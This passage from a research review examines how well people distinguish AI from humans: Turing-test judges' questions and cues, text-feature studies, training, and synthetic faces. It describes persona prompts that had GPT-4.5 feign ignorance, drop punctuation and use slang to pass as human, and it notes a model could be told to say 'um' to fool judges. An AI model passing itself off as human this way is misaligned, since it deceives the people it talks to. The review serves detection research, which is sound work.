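In the teammate study, we can check the result by counting instead of using the formula. Overall, 44 per cent of the teammates were AIs. The share was 47 per cent among those whom participants called AI, 42 per cent among those they called human, and 43 per cent among the "not sure" cases. An outsider who knew a participant's verdict would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the teammate was an AI.

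The invented detector is far better than any of these judges, but if 1 per cent of cases are AIs, most of its alarms are still wrong. Out of 10,000 cases, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 AIs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 people, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Its "human" verdicts are wrong only about one time in a thousand.

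Whether to act on an alarm that is probably false depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With 495 false alarms for every 90 correct ones, acting is worthwhile if a miss does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false accusation. That may well be true for a bank that responds with one extra security question, but it is not true for a university that expels the student.

When half the items in a laboratory test come from AIs, alarms look more trustworthy than they would be where AIs are rare. *Warning* (2023), which tested whether people can recognise fake speech, acknowledged that its listeners met fakes far more often than people did in ordinary life. The share of fakes has surely grown since then, but it will differ between a family group chat and the replies to a political post. Anyone applying Bayes' rule therefore needs the share for the place where the message appeared, as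 well as hit and false-alarm rates for the kind of AI they are likely to meet there.

Asking more judges helps if they make their mistakes independently. At the 2024 rates, each "AI" verdict multiplies the odds by about 1.4, so nine independent judges would all have to say "AI" to raise a 5 per cent probability above one half. But real judges share many ideas about how machines write. If the judges who took Cynthia Clay for a computer in 1991 all did so because they thought she knew too much about Shakespeare to be human, their verdicts together gave little more evidence than one would have.

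## What judges ask and which signs they trust

Turing imagined interrogators asking about mathematics, chess and poetry, but the San Diego judges mostly made small talk. Their questions, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts, show what people now think separates a human from a machine. Several experiments have tested whether those ideas are right.

### What the San Diego judges asked

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to label the transcripts of the five-minute games by the judge's approach, because in earlier studies it had agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. A game could have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

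| Approach | Share of games | Typical topics |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 61% | The witness's day, job or home town |
| Social and emotional probing | 50% | Opinions, feelings, jokes |
| Direct question | 19% | Whether the witness is human |
| Situation | 13% | The weather, the time, the game's screen |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 12% | Logic, arithmetic, recent news |

Few judges set the kind of problem Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen suggest that computers are now so good at such problems that people no longer see solving them as a sign that someone is human.

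Judges were most often right in games where they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried to make the witness ignore its instructions. Few judges did either. Questions about the weather and about human experience, such as what warmth feels like, were among the least useful. Models learn from a great deal of writing about human experience, so answers about it may be easy for them to imitate. Jones and Bergen had told the machines to make an educated guess about the weather.

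These are only correlations. The judges chose their own questions, and a judge who thinks of an unusual one may be better at spotting machines whatever they ask. Some odd messages may also have been reactions to an odd witness. A judge who got nonsense from ELIZA might well have sent nonsense back, and most judges identified ELIZA as a machine anyway.

Of the two groups of judges, students asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. Students were also more accurate, but their choice of questions probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because they did better than Prolific workers with every approach except one. To find out whether a question works, researchers would have to assign questions to judges at random.

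### The reasons they gave

After each verdict, judges explained their choice. The most common type of reason, at 27 per cent, was the witness's writing style, such as slang, typing errors or short replies. Another 23 per cent concerned how the conversation went, such as whether the witness dodged questions. Many judges could only report a gut feeling.

Judges were most often right when they cited how a witness handled questions, or a witness's lack of knowledge. One wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." In 1991, judges took Cynthia Clay for a computer because she knew too much. The San Diego judges who took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human were using the same idea, with more success.

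A machine can also pretend to be ignorant, though. In the persona prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model to play a 19-year-old without "expansive world knowledge". They also told it to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use some slang and usually reply in fewer than five words. These instructions cover most of the stylistic signs in their list of reasons judges gave. Jones and Bergen thank a colleague, Sydney Taylor, for help with both the prompt and the list, so the prompt may well have drawn on what earlier judges had said.

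The success rate of each reason is an average over all the machines, including ELIZA and the models without a persona. A reason that works on average could still fail against GPT-4.5 with the persona, and the judges' confidence suggests that many did. More confident judges were more often right against ELIZA and GPT-4o, but more often wrong against GPT-4.5 with the persona. The judges who were confident but wrong must have noticed something they took for a strong sign of a human.

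Some judges mistook even ELIZA for a human because of their ideas about machines. One was 100 per cent sure that it was a "typical confused person". Another judged it human because it was not helping, "which AI doesn't know how to do".

### Colloquial Finnish

Judges in the Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2 gave a verdict and a reason after every question. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these 178 interim assessments by what the judge had mainly relied on. They scored each group by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. A score of 1 means always right, −1 means always wrong, and guessing would give about 0.

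| What the judge relied on | Assessments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half the judges began with language, which had the worst score and did significantly worse than the other approaches taken together. Signs of a personal self did slightly better than the rest. Knowledge of how language models behave had the highest score, but with only 24 assessments this could be luck. The categories are also rather loose, since the two researchers at first disagreed about 69 of the 178 assessments and settled them by discussion.

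The most misleading sign was colloquial Finnish. Sixteen judges mentioned it in 23 assessments, always as evidence of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answered, in casual spoken Finnish, to worry less about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge wrongly chose the first as the human, citing a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

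Without those 23 assessments, the judges would have been right 64 times and wrong 55 times (54 per cent correct). Colloquial Finnish therefore explains why they were wrong slightly more often than right overall, but without it they would still have been close to chance.

The model had written itself a prompt with instructions to write casually, using everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. The human participants had no such instructions, and some may have written more formally because they were taking part in a university study.

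The judges' rule made sense for catching people. In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to a group, language had consistently been the best guide because outsiders made mistakes in the local way of speaking. ChatGPT 5.2 did not make mistakes in the same way. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that judges need realistic ideas about what AI can do as well as knowledge of their own community.

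Knowledge of a particular community may still help a judge. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but gave unconvincing answers about fear and training discipline. The San Diego judges got little from questions about human experience, but they mostly asked about experiences that everyone has and many people have written about. A climber asking about climbing may have a better idea of what a real answer sounds like.

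### Missing information or misread information

The Finnish judges misread one sign. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between judges misreading signs and having no signs to read. They also measured which signs their judges used and whether the judges took each one to indicate a human or a machine.

The researchers used the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read about a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain a character's behavior. They kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the source from a mistake about the story. They then paired 119 answers by GPT-4 and 120 by GPT-5 with human answers to the same stories. The models had no instructions to sound human. Each judge saw one pair and had to find either the AI's answer or the human's, then explain the choice.

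#### What the answers contained

The researchers' statistical model for telling the answers apart used 12 features that judges had mentioned in their explanations: length, typing errors, redundancy, detail, punctuation, readability, analytical tone, variety of vocabulary, conversational tone, references to emotions, references to social life, and factual errors.

For each pair, the model takes the difference between the two answers on every feature, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results. In essence:

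probability that the first answer is human = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Here x₁ might be how much longer the first answer is, and w₁ how strongly extra length suggests a human. A negative weight means the feature suggests an AI. The researchers calculated the weights from pairs whose sources they knew.

The model was correct for 98.3 per cent of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5 per cent of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were identifiable because they were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors.

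#### How well judges did

People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all served as judges. The last column adds the division by √2 that Zhao and colleagues left out.

| Judge | AI answers by | Asked to find | Published d' | d' divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | The AI | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| People | GPT-4 | The human | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| People | GPT-5 | The AI | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| People | GPT-5 | The human | 0.27 | 0.19 |
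| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | The AI | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | The human | −1.11 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | The AI | 2.09 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | The human | 2.01 | 1.42 |

With GPT-5's answers, people were right about 65 per cent of the time when looking for the AI and 55 per cent when looking for the human. The statistical model did far better, but it had learned from labelled pairs, while each person judged a single pair without practice.

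Zhao's judges did better when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the human. This is odd, because identifying one answer's source also identifies the other's. The question may affect which signs people look for. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human, which may have lowered the judges' accuracy somewhat.

GPT-5 was a much better judge than people. The researchers calculated d' separately for each pair from only four verdicts in each order, which limits it to a maximum of about 2.6, and GPT-5's published scores are close to that maximum. However, GPT-5 judged only its own answers, so it might do less well with another model's.

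#### Which features judges used

Zhao and colleagues then fitted the same type of model to the judges' choices, which gave a second set of weights for how strongly each feature moved a judge towards "human". They compared the two sets using overlap and alignment. Overlap measures whether judges relied on the informative features, regardless of whether they took them as signs of a human or a machine. Alignment also takes that direction into account, and runs from −1 to 1.

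Suppose only length and typing errors matter. In the texts, length has a weight of −3, because longer answers tend to be the AI's, and typing errors have a weight of +1. A judge who believes that people write longer answers might have weights of +3 and +1. Both sets of weights have a size of √(3² + 1²), or √10, so:

overlap = (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 1

alignment = (−3 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8

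This judge pays attention to exactly the right features but reads the more important one backwards.

GPT-4 came close to this when asked to pick the human, with an overlap of 0.84 and an alignment of −0.76. It relied mainly on length, the best clue available, but tended to choose the longer answer even when asked to pick the human's.

People read length correctly in the GPT-4 pairs, with an alignment of 0.78 when looking for the AI and 0.70 when looking for the human. In the GPT-5 pairs, the figures fell to 0.62 and 0.35. People still gave length a lot of weight, although it no longer separated the AI from the human. They made little use of punctuation and typing errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying a rule they had learned from older models.

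#### Whether judges know what they used

The researchers also compared the features judges mentioned in their explanations with the features that predicted their choices. The two matched fairly well for the GPT-4 pairs, with an alignment of about 0.63. But when judges looked for GPT-5's answer, the overlap was no greater than chance.

GPT-5 was a better judge than people but worse at explaining its verdicts, with an alignment of 0.30 between its stated reasons and its choices. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI but treated it as a sign of a human when choosing.

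We should therefore be careful with the reasons the San Diego and Finnish judges gave, because a judge who writes "they had a typo" may have been influenced more by something else.

Results from short written answers may not carry over to live conversation, where a machine with a persona can change its punctuation and make mistakes on purpose. Still, conversations seem to contain usable differences too. *HAL* (2026) analyzed 557 of the San Diego games and identified characteristics that repeatedly distinguished the human's side from the machine's.

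### Signs that go out of date

As signs, typing errors and bad grammar have had a similar history to length. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), people judged whether humans or AI had written self-descriptions. They took grammatical problems, long words and rare word combinations as signs of AI, although these were more typical of the human texts. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human, although these were just as common in the AI texts. Even if they had used only the valid signs, they would have been right 58.8 per cent of the time.

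By 2025, some San Diego judges were citing errors as signs of a human. This test would have been correct for GPT-5's answers in the Strange Stories study, but it could easily mislead a judge when a machine has been told to leave out apostrophes.

People who often use language models may be better at recognising AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers judged 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who did not use language models for writing caught 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI. The five who often used them for writing caught 93 per cent and mislabelled 3 per cent of the human articles.

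The non-users treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought that people made fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. The frequent users knew which words ChatGPT overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than machines do.

Nine people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, especially since the researchers recruited four of the five after seeing how well the first had done. But those four also did well, so the first person's result was probably not a fluke.

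Even an expert's rule can suddenly stop working. One of the five experts relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing. This expert caught 87 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 17 per cent of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro. When Russell and colleagues had o1-pro make its articles sound more human, this expert caught none of them, while the other four still caught more than 85 per cent.

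Frequent chatbot users in the Strange Stories study were better than others at finding GPT-5's answers. They dropped the old rule about length and used punctuation and typing errors instead. But they were no better at finding the human's answer, and they had no advantage with GPT-4. In the San Diego study, frequent users did no better than other judges. This may be because using chatbots teaches people how models normally write, which helps less when a model is playing a character.

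Feedback can correct judges' false ideas about AI writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers each compared 17 pairs of texts, each with one by a person and one by GPT-4o. One group found out whether they were right after each pair, and the other only at the end. Many participants started with wrong ideas about how stiff or readable AI writing was. Those who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better at knowing when they were likely to be right.

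Without immediate feedback, participants made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. The San Diego judges, who also got no feedback between rounds, showed the same pattern when they faced GPT-4.5 with the persona.

### A written hint

Telling judges what to look for is quicker than letting them learn by trial and error. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students. The students read 20 medical conversations, ten with a human patient and ten in which GPT-4o answered the same doctor's questions. Half the students first received a short hint that computer responses tend to be more formal and structured, avoid fillers such as "um", repeat fewer words and are sometimes longer and more detailed.

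The published counts, from 47 students, give these results:

| Judges | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 32.2% | 22.2% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| With the hint | 51.7% | 15.4% | 1.06 | 0.49 |

Accuracy rose from 55 to 68 per cent. Unlike the warnings described in the previous section, which mostly made people readier to say "AI", this hint more than tripled sensitivity and only slightly changed the criterion. Students with the hint caught more AIs without accusing more humans. (The drop in false alarms could be chance, but the rise in hits is unlikely to be.)

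The hint worked partly because of how the researchers designed the test. Doctors played the human "patients" in spoken interviews, and the students read the transcripts, whereas GPT-4o's answers were written. "Um" therefore helped to separate speech from writing, and it would have been much less useful if the humans had typed their answers.

Part of the hint was also misleading. In the full set of conversations, GPT-4o used about 27,500 words and the human patients about 30,400, so the machine's answers were shorter overall. The advice about repetition was correct, since the humans repeated words more often.

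Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues based the hint on conversations like those in the test, and GPT-4o was not told that judges would look for these signs. Someone who wanted to fool the students could have added one line to the prompt asking the model to say "um" and repeat itself.

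## Synthetic faces judged more real than photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, showed 315 paid participants one face at a time and asked whether it was real or computer-made. Each participant judged 128 faces from a set of 400 synthetic faces and 400 photographs matched for age, race, gender and general appearance. On average, participants were right 48.2 per cent of the time.

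The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The first adjusts its output until the second can no longer tell the two apart.

Accuracy averaged 48.2 per cent across White, Black, East Asian and South Asian faces. With no bias towards either answer, that corresponds to a d' of about −0.09. Overall, this looks like guessing, and the paper's title describes the faces as "indistinguishable". Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *AI Hyperrealism*, with White faces separated from the rest.

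| Faces | Synthetic called human | Photographs called human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41% |
| All others | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50% |

Judges did much worse than chance on White faces, with a mean d' of −0.59. They could not tell synthetic faces from photographs among the other faces. White faces made up only a quarter of the set, so overall accuracy was about 48 per cent. An overall accuracy near 50 per cent can therefore hide a strong effect for some of the faces.

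### Confident and wrong

Miller and colleagues then showed the same White faces to 124 new judges, all White Americans recruited through Prolific. Each judge saw 100 faces one at a time, half of them synthetic, decided whether each was human or AI, and rated their confidence. They called 65.9 per cent of the synthetic faces human, compared with 51.1 per cent of the photographs, and their mean d' was −0.49. Four of the five faces they most often called human were synthetic, and four of the five they most often called AI were photographs.

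Judges saw only one face at a time, so this is a yes/no task, and the formula for three-party tests doesn't apply. The paper calls it a two-alternative forced choice because judges had two answers to choose from.

Judges who made more mistakes about synthetic faces tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.39). With photographs, more confident judges made slightly fewer mistakes. Both patterns could arise if confident judges said "human" more often, since that answer is wrong for every synthetic face and right for every photograph.

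Miller and colleagues therefore also calculated meta-d', which measures how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It was negative for 59 per cent of the judges, which means they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. About half of all judges had both a negative d' and a negative meta-d'.

Miller and colleagues call this a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people are the least aware of their incompetence. A simpler explanation is that judges misread the signs of a real face, which is enough to make their confidence misleading without any separate failure of self-knowledge. If a judge believes that regular features are a sign of a real person, when they are more typical of synthetic faces, the judge will be most certain about the most regular faces and wrong about most of them. The San Diego judges' misplaced confidence about GPT-4.5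 with the persona may have had the same cause.

### Five minutes of training

If judges misread the signs, training may correct this. Gray and colleagues tried such training in 2025 with faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. They chose 80 synthetic faces and 80 photographs, three-quarters of them White, and left out faces obscured by hats, glasses or anything else.

Some of the judges were super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. They had scored at least two standard deviations above average on at least three tests of remembering or matching faces. The controls came from Prolific and from a database of volunteers with ordinary scores on similar tests.

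Training took about five minutes. Judges first saw six synthetic faces with visible flaws, each with a note describing the flaw, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then classified ten faces, learning after each whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again. The trained and untrained judges were different people, so nobody could benefit from having seen the test faces before.

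| Judges | Training | Hits | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | No | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Prolific controls | No | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Database controls | No | 30% | −0.47 | 0.38 |
| Super-recognisers | Yes | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Prolific controls | Yes | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Without training, both control groups judged the synthetic faces more real than the photographs. Super-recognisers did not, but they couldn't tell the two apart either. After training, super-recognisers could tell them apart moderately well. The controls improved only to chance, so they no longer judged the synthetic faces more real, but they still couldn't distinguish them from photographs.

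Training changed both sensitivity and criterion. Untrained judges leaned towards answering "real", while trained judges leaned neither way. That shift alone would have increased the number of synthetic faces caught, so not all of the increase reflects better skill. If the Prolific controls had kept their d' of −0.49 and only lost their leaning, they would have caught about 40 per cent of the synthetic faces and wrongly rejected about 60 per cent of the photographs. The trained judges caught 51 per cent and, judging from their d' and c, rejected about the same share of photographs.

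The super-recognisers' improvement was clearer. Their d' and c imply that they correctly identified 41 per cent of the synthetic faces without training and 64 per cent with it, while mistaking about 37 per cent of the real photographs for synthetic faces in both cases.

Trained judges also took longer. The Prolific controls spent about 3.0 seconds on a face, compared with 1.6 seconds without training, and the super-recognisers spent 4.3 seconds, compared with 2.2. Looking longer may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. Among untrained judges, the database controls took about as long as the super-recognisers but did no better than the faster Prolific controls.

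Super-recognisers also do not seem to owe their advantage to noticing flaws. If they already noticed flaws, training in spotting them should have helped them less than it helped the controls, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. Gray and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers use other aspects of a face. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), a statement about a separate Australian study, describes their advantage as modest, with a lot of overlap between super-recognisers and other people.

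#### Training without flaws

Training people to spot flaws in AI-generated faces is of little use if the next generator won't make those flaws, or if someone choosing a fake profile picture discards the images that have them. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, instead directed people's attention to general impressions. According to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), these were distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. People saw faces labelled human or AI and rated them on each quality, but were not told how to use the qualities to decide whether a face was real.

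All 45 participants got better at judging faces they had not trained on, and their average accuracy nearly doubled, so it can't have started much above 50 per cent. Their confidence began to match their accuracy only after training. A control group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation, and a team in Canada replicated the result online.

This is a much larger gain than Gray and colleagues achieved with ordinary judges, although the faces and the length of training also differed. The gain also fits the idea that untrained judges notice the relevant differences but draw the wrong conclusion from them. So far, the researchers have demonstrated the training's effect only with StyleGAN faces.

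### Two faces side by side

When judges lean towards answering "real", a negative d' from a one-face task leaves some doubt about whether synthetic faces look more real than photographs on average. As with the undergraduates' verdicts on GPT-4o, the negative d' could arise just because photographs vary more than synthetic faces in how real they look.

Gray and colleagues removed this doubt by showing new judges a synthetic face and a photograph together and having them choose the one that was not real. The two faces appeared to be of the same gender and ethnicity.

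| Judges | Correct without training | d' | Correct with training | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 54% | 0.18 | 64% | 0.58 |
| Prolific controls | 42% | −0.32 | 48% | −0.09 |
| Database controls | 42% | −0.31 | Not tested | |

A general tendency to answer "real" gives a judge no reason to prefer either face, so on its own it would produce about 50 per cent correct answers. Both groups of untrained controls were right only 42 per cent of the time, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The controls must have found the synthetic face more convincing more often than not.

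Scored as in a three-party test, the synthetic faces had a win rate of 58 per cent. That is close to the 56 per cent LLaMa achieved with the persona in the five-minute games, and well below GPT-4.5's 73 per cent.

Training helped less reliably with pairs of faces than with single faces. It made controls less accurate on 28 of the 80 synthetic faces and super-recognisers less accurate on 20, compared with nine and three in the single-face task. Part of the reason may be that the photograph in a pair can also make the pair harder to judge after training.

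#### An earlier test with silicone masks

The paired design is older than the current generators. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019) used it in *More human than human* with pictures of people wearing hyper-realistic silicone masks, and compared it to a Turing test. They told 240 volunteers in York and Kyoto that each pair contained one mask and one real face, and asked who was wearing the mask. Volunteers were wrong about a third of the time when they had half a second to look, and about a fifth of the time when they had no time limit.

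The researchers also included ordinary party masks, which served much the same purpose as ELIZA. Volunteers picked out these masks about 98 per cent of the time, so they were clearly paying attention.

The title refers to the mistakes, in which a volunteer picked a real face as the mask when an actual mask was beside it. These mistakes don't show that masks look more human than faces, because a judge who can't decide will guess and be wrong half the time. Overall, volunteers chose correctly well over half the time, with a d' of about 0.6 for brief views and 1.2 for unlimited ones, so this is not hyperrealism as defined in the first section.

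The masks were more successful when nobody was expecting one. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people saw a mask wearer in person. Only two of the 160 mentioned the mask unprompted, and another three did after a hint.

### Faces from newer generators

StyleGAN produces little besides faces, and users typically can't specify the kind of person or background they want. Most people who generate images now use general-purpose generators such as ChatGPT's, which follow written instructions. Two experiments with ChatGPT portraits had opposite results.

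Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, started with 96 of the photographs Nightingale and Farid had used. They showed each one to ChatGPT and asked it for an image of a new, fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity, with the same background and lighting. They then adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each image to match its photograph more closely.

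The 110 judges, who saw the pictures one at a time, were right 43 per cent of the time. Their mean d' was −0.50, almost the same as for the StyleGAN faces, and they leaned strongly towards "real", with a c of 0.51. A statistical model estimated that a typical judge would catch a typical synthetic face only 20 per cent of the time. (The plain average was higher, at about 28 per cent.)

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, also used ChatGPT and photographs from the same large collection, and added Google's Imagen 3. They had each generator write a prompt to recreate a photograph and then follow that prompt. The 1,664 participants were right 85 per cent of the time. They identified about 81 per cent of the ChatGPT portraits and 89 per cent of the Imagen ones. Their d' was about 2.1, with almost no bias towards either answer.

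In Kim and Kim's study, people who said they were good at detecting AI images tended to be more accurate, whereas in Miller's experiment the most confident judges made the most mistakes about synthetic faces. We would expect the more confident people to be more accurate if Kim and Kim's participants were mostly interpreting the cues correctly.

Retouching is a plausible reason why ChatGPT's faces fooled people in one experiment but not in the other. Kim and Kim's participants most often said they relied on a painting-like appearance, texture or intuition. Among those using phones, people who mentioned texture were four percentage points more accurate than people who didn't, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other strategies. Kramer and colleagues may have removed some of these signs when they matched the faces' blur and colour to those of an ordinary photograph.

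The experiments differed in other ways. Kim and Kim gave participants four practice portraits with the answers, while Kramer and colleagues gave no feedback. Kim and Kim's participants were volunteers who found the test through online communities and social media, so many may have been unusually interested in AI images. The two teams also describe different image generators inside ChatGPT. To find out whether retouching matters, researchers could randomly assign judges to see the same portraits with or without it.

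Accuracy also fell with age in Kim and Kim's experiment, by about 0.6 percentage points per year among phone users and 0.2 among computer users. Two groups of phone users 20 years apart in age might therefore differ by about 12 points on the same pictures.

Results with other generators mostly fall between these two. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to distinguish carefully chosen Midjourney images from photographs and were right 54 per cent of the time. Ivory and colleagues made faces with a diffusion model, which forms an image by gradually removing random noise. Judges called these faces real less often than they did photographs, so the faces were not hyperreal either.

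#### Faces that judges know

StyleGAN invents people, so judges can't know what they should look like. In a second experiment, Kramer and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT for new pictures of 100 celebrities. Judges saw each celebrity's name with either the real or the synthetic picture. They were right 52 per cent of the time, and their d' of 0.10 was not reliably different from zero. The synthetic pictures were therefore about as convincing as the photographs, rather than more convincing.

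Knowing the celebrity's face well mainly made judges more likely to accept the picture as real. The estimated chance of correctly accepting a photograph rose from 59 per cent for the least familiar faces to 79 per cent for the most familiar. The chance of identifying a synthetic picture fell slightly, from 34 to 29 per cent.

Comparison photographs helped more. When Kramer and colleagues put two photographs of the celebrity, labelled as real, beside the picture, d' rose to 0.46. They then removed the labels and asked new judges which of the three pictures, if any, was synthetic. The judges identified the synthetic picture in only a third of the sets that contained one.

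### A 2026 test without the effect

Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found no hyperrealism even though all the faces they used were White. Their 54 participants correctly classified 64.9 per cent of the synthetic faces and 64.7 per cent of the photographs. These rates give a d' of about 0.76 and a c of almost exactly zero.

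The synthetic faces came from a commercial website, Generated Photos, and the photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a standard collection for psychology experiments. The researchers cropped every picture to an oval, removing the hair, and converted it to greyscale. Losing this information might make the task harder.

However, participants had already seen each face twice before they classified it, first when they rated its attractiveness and then when they picked it out from a pair in a memory test. Sulimani and colleagues suggest that the earlier viewings may have helped them notice what the synthetic faces had in common. Two-thirds of the participants said they had used texture or surface details, such as smooth skin or a lack of blemishes.

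The memory test provides some evidence that the synthetic faces looked alike. When both faces in a pair were synthetic, participants identified the one they had seen 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent when both were photographs.

Participants also rated the synthetic faces more attractive (4.6 out of 7, versus 3.6 for the photographs). Synthetic faces can therefore be more appealing than photographs without seeming more real.

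### When the effect appears

The table compares untrained judges' results for single faces. Some of the percentages and d' values are calculated from other published figures, and the d' values for Kim and Kim and for Sulimani and colleagues come from averages across judges.

| Experiment | Source of synthetic faces | Synthetic called real | Photographs called real | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, new judges | StyleGAN2 | 66% | 51% | −0.49 |
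| Gray and colleagues, Prolific controls | StyleGAN3 | 69% | about 54% | −0.49 |
| Kramer and colleagues, fictional people | ChatGPT, retouched | about 72% | 58% | −0.50 |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | 35% | 65% | 0.76 |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT and Imagen 3 | 15% | 86% | 2.1 |

The type of generator affects how convincing the faces are, but newer generators don't necessarily make more convincing ones. StyleGAN3 dates from 2021, yet judges found its faces harder to identify as synthetic than the ChatGPT and Imagen portraits that Kim and Kim made in July 2025.

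The race of the faces matters for StyleGAN2. Miller and colleagues point out that about 69 per cent of its training faces were White, which could have made it better at producing White faces. Gray's judges also tended to be better at spotting non-White StyleGAN3 faces. But hyperrealism is probably not limited to White faces. Kramer's set had equal numbers of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, and its average d' was clearly negative, though that average could hide differences between the groups.

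#### Discarding the failures

Researchers often remove flawed images before the test. Miller and colleagues say the synthetic faces they used had passed a check for obvious faults, such as an extra face in the background. They defend this by arguing that people who use such faces outside the laboratory also discard flawed ones.

Screening out generated faces with obvious faults is reasonable for estimating how convincing a chosen profile picture will be. But it can exaggerate how real a generator's faces look in general, since nobody discards photographs for looking fake. Suppose a generator's faces look as real as photographs on average, and a researcher removes the least convincing tenth. If judges see the faces as the researcher does, the remaining ones will look more real than photographs by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researcher would have to remove about three faces in ten to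 produce a difference of 0.49. A check for obvious faults may well remove fewer, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but none of these experiments compared screened faces with unscreened ones.

#### Which photographs the faces compete with

The photographs in the StyleGAN experiments came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 were trained on the same collection, so judges couldn't rely on differences in cropping or camera style to tell the synthetic faces from the real ones. But we learn little from these experiments about how StyleGAN faces would compare with passport or studio photographs.

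Sulimani and colleagues took their photographs and synthetic faces from unrelated sources, so their participants may have been noticing differences in lighting or image processing. Removing the colour and background would have reduced these differences but might not have eliminated them. Using photographs from a generator's training set is not enough to produce hyperrealism, though, because Kim and Kim also used Flickr-Faces-HQ and did not find it.

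Although the experiments had many judges, they are also not fully independent, because some reused the same faces. Miller and colleagues showed new judges the faces from the earlier experiment, so their result shows that the effect was not limited to the first group of judges, but not that it occurs with other faces. Gray and colleagues chose a new set of faces and still found the effect. Kramer and colleagues made new synthetic faces but reused old photographs, and the photographs their judges mistook for synthetic tended to be the ones that had misled Nightingale and Farid's participants (a correlation of 0.66). Some real people apparently look artificial to different groups of judges, so a test that includes many of them will make any generator look better.

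## Cloned and synthetic voices

Some synthetic voices are clones, which imitate a particular person, and others are generic. To make a clone, a system takes a few seconds or minutes of someone's speech and then reads out any text in a similar voice. To get a generic voice, the user describes one, such as a young woman's voice with a British accent, or picks a stock voice from a menu. Listeners recognize generic voices as synthetic fairly often but have great trouble detecting good clones.

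### Clones, generic voices and real speakers

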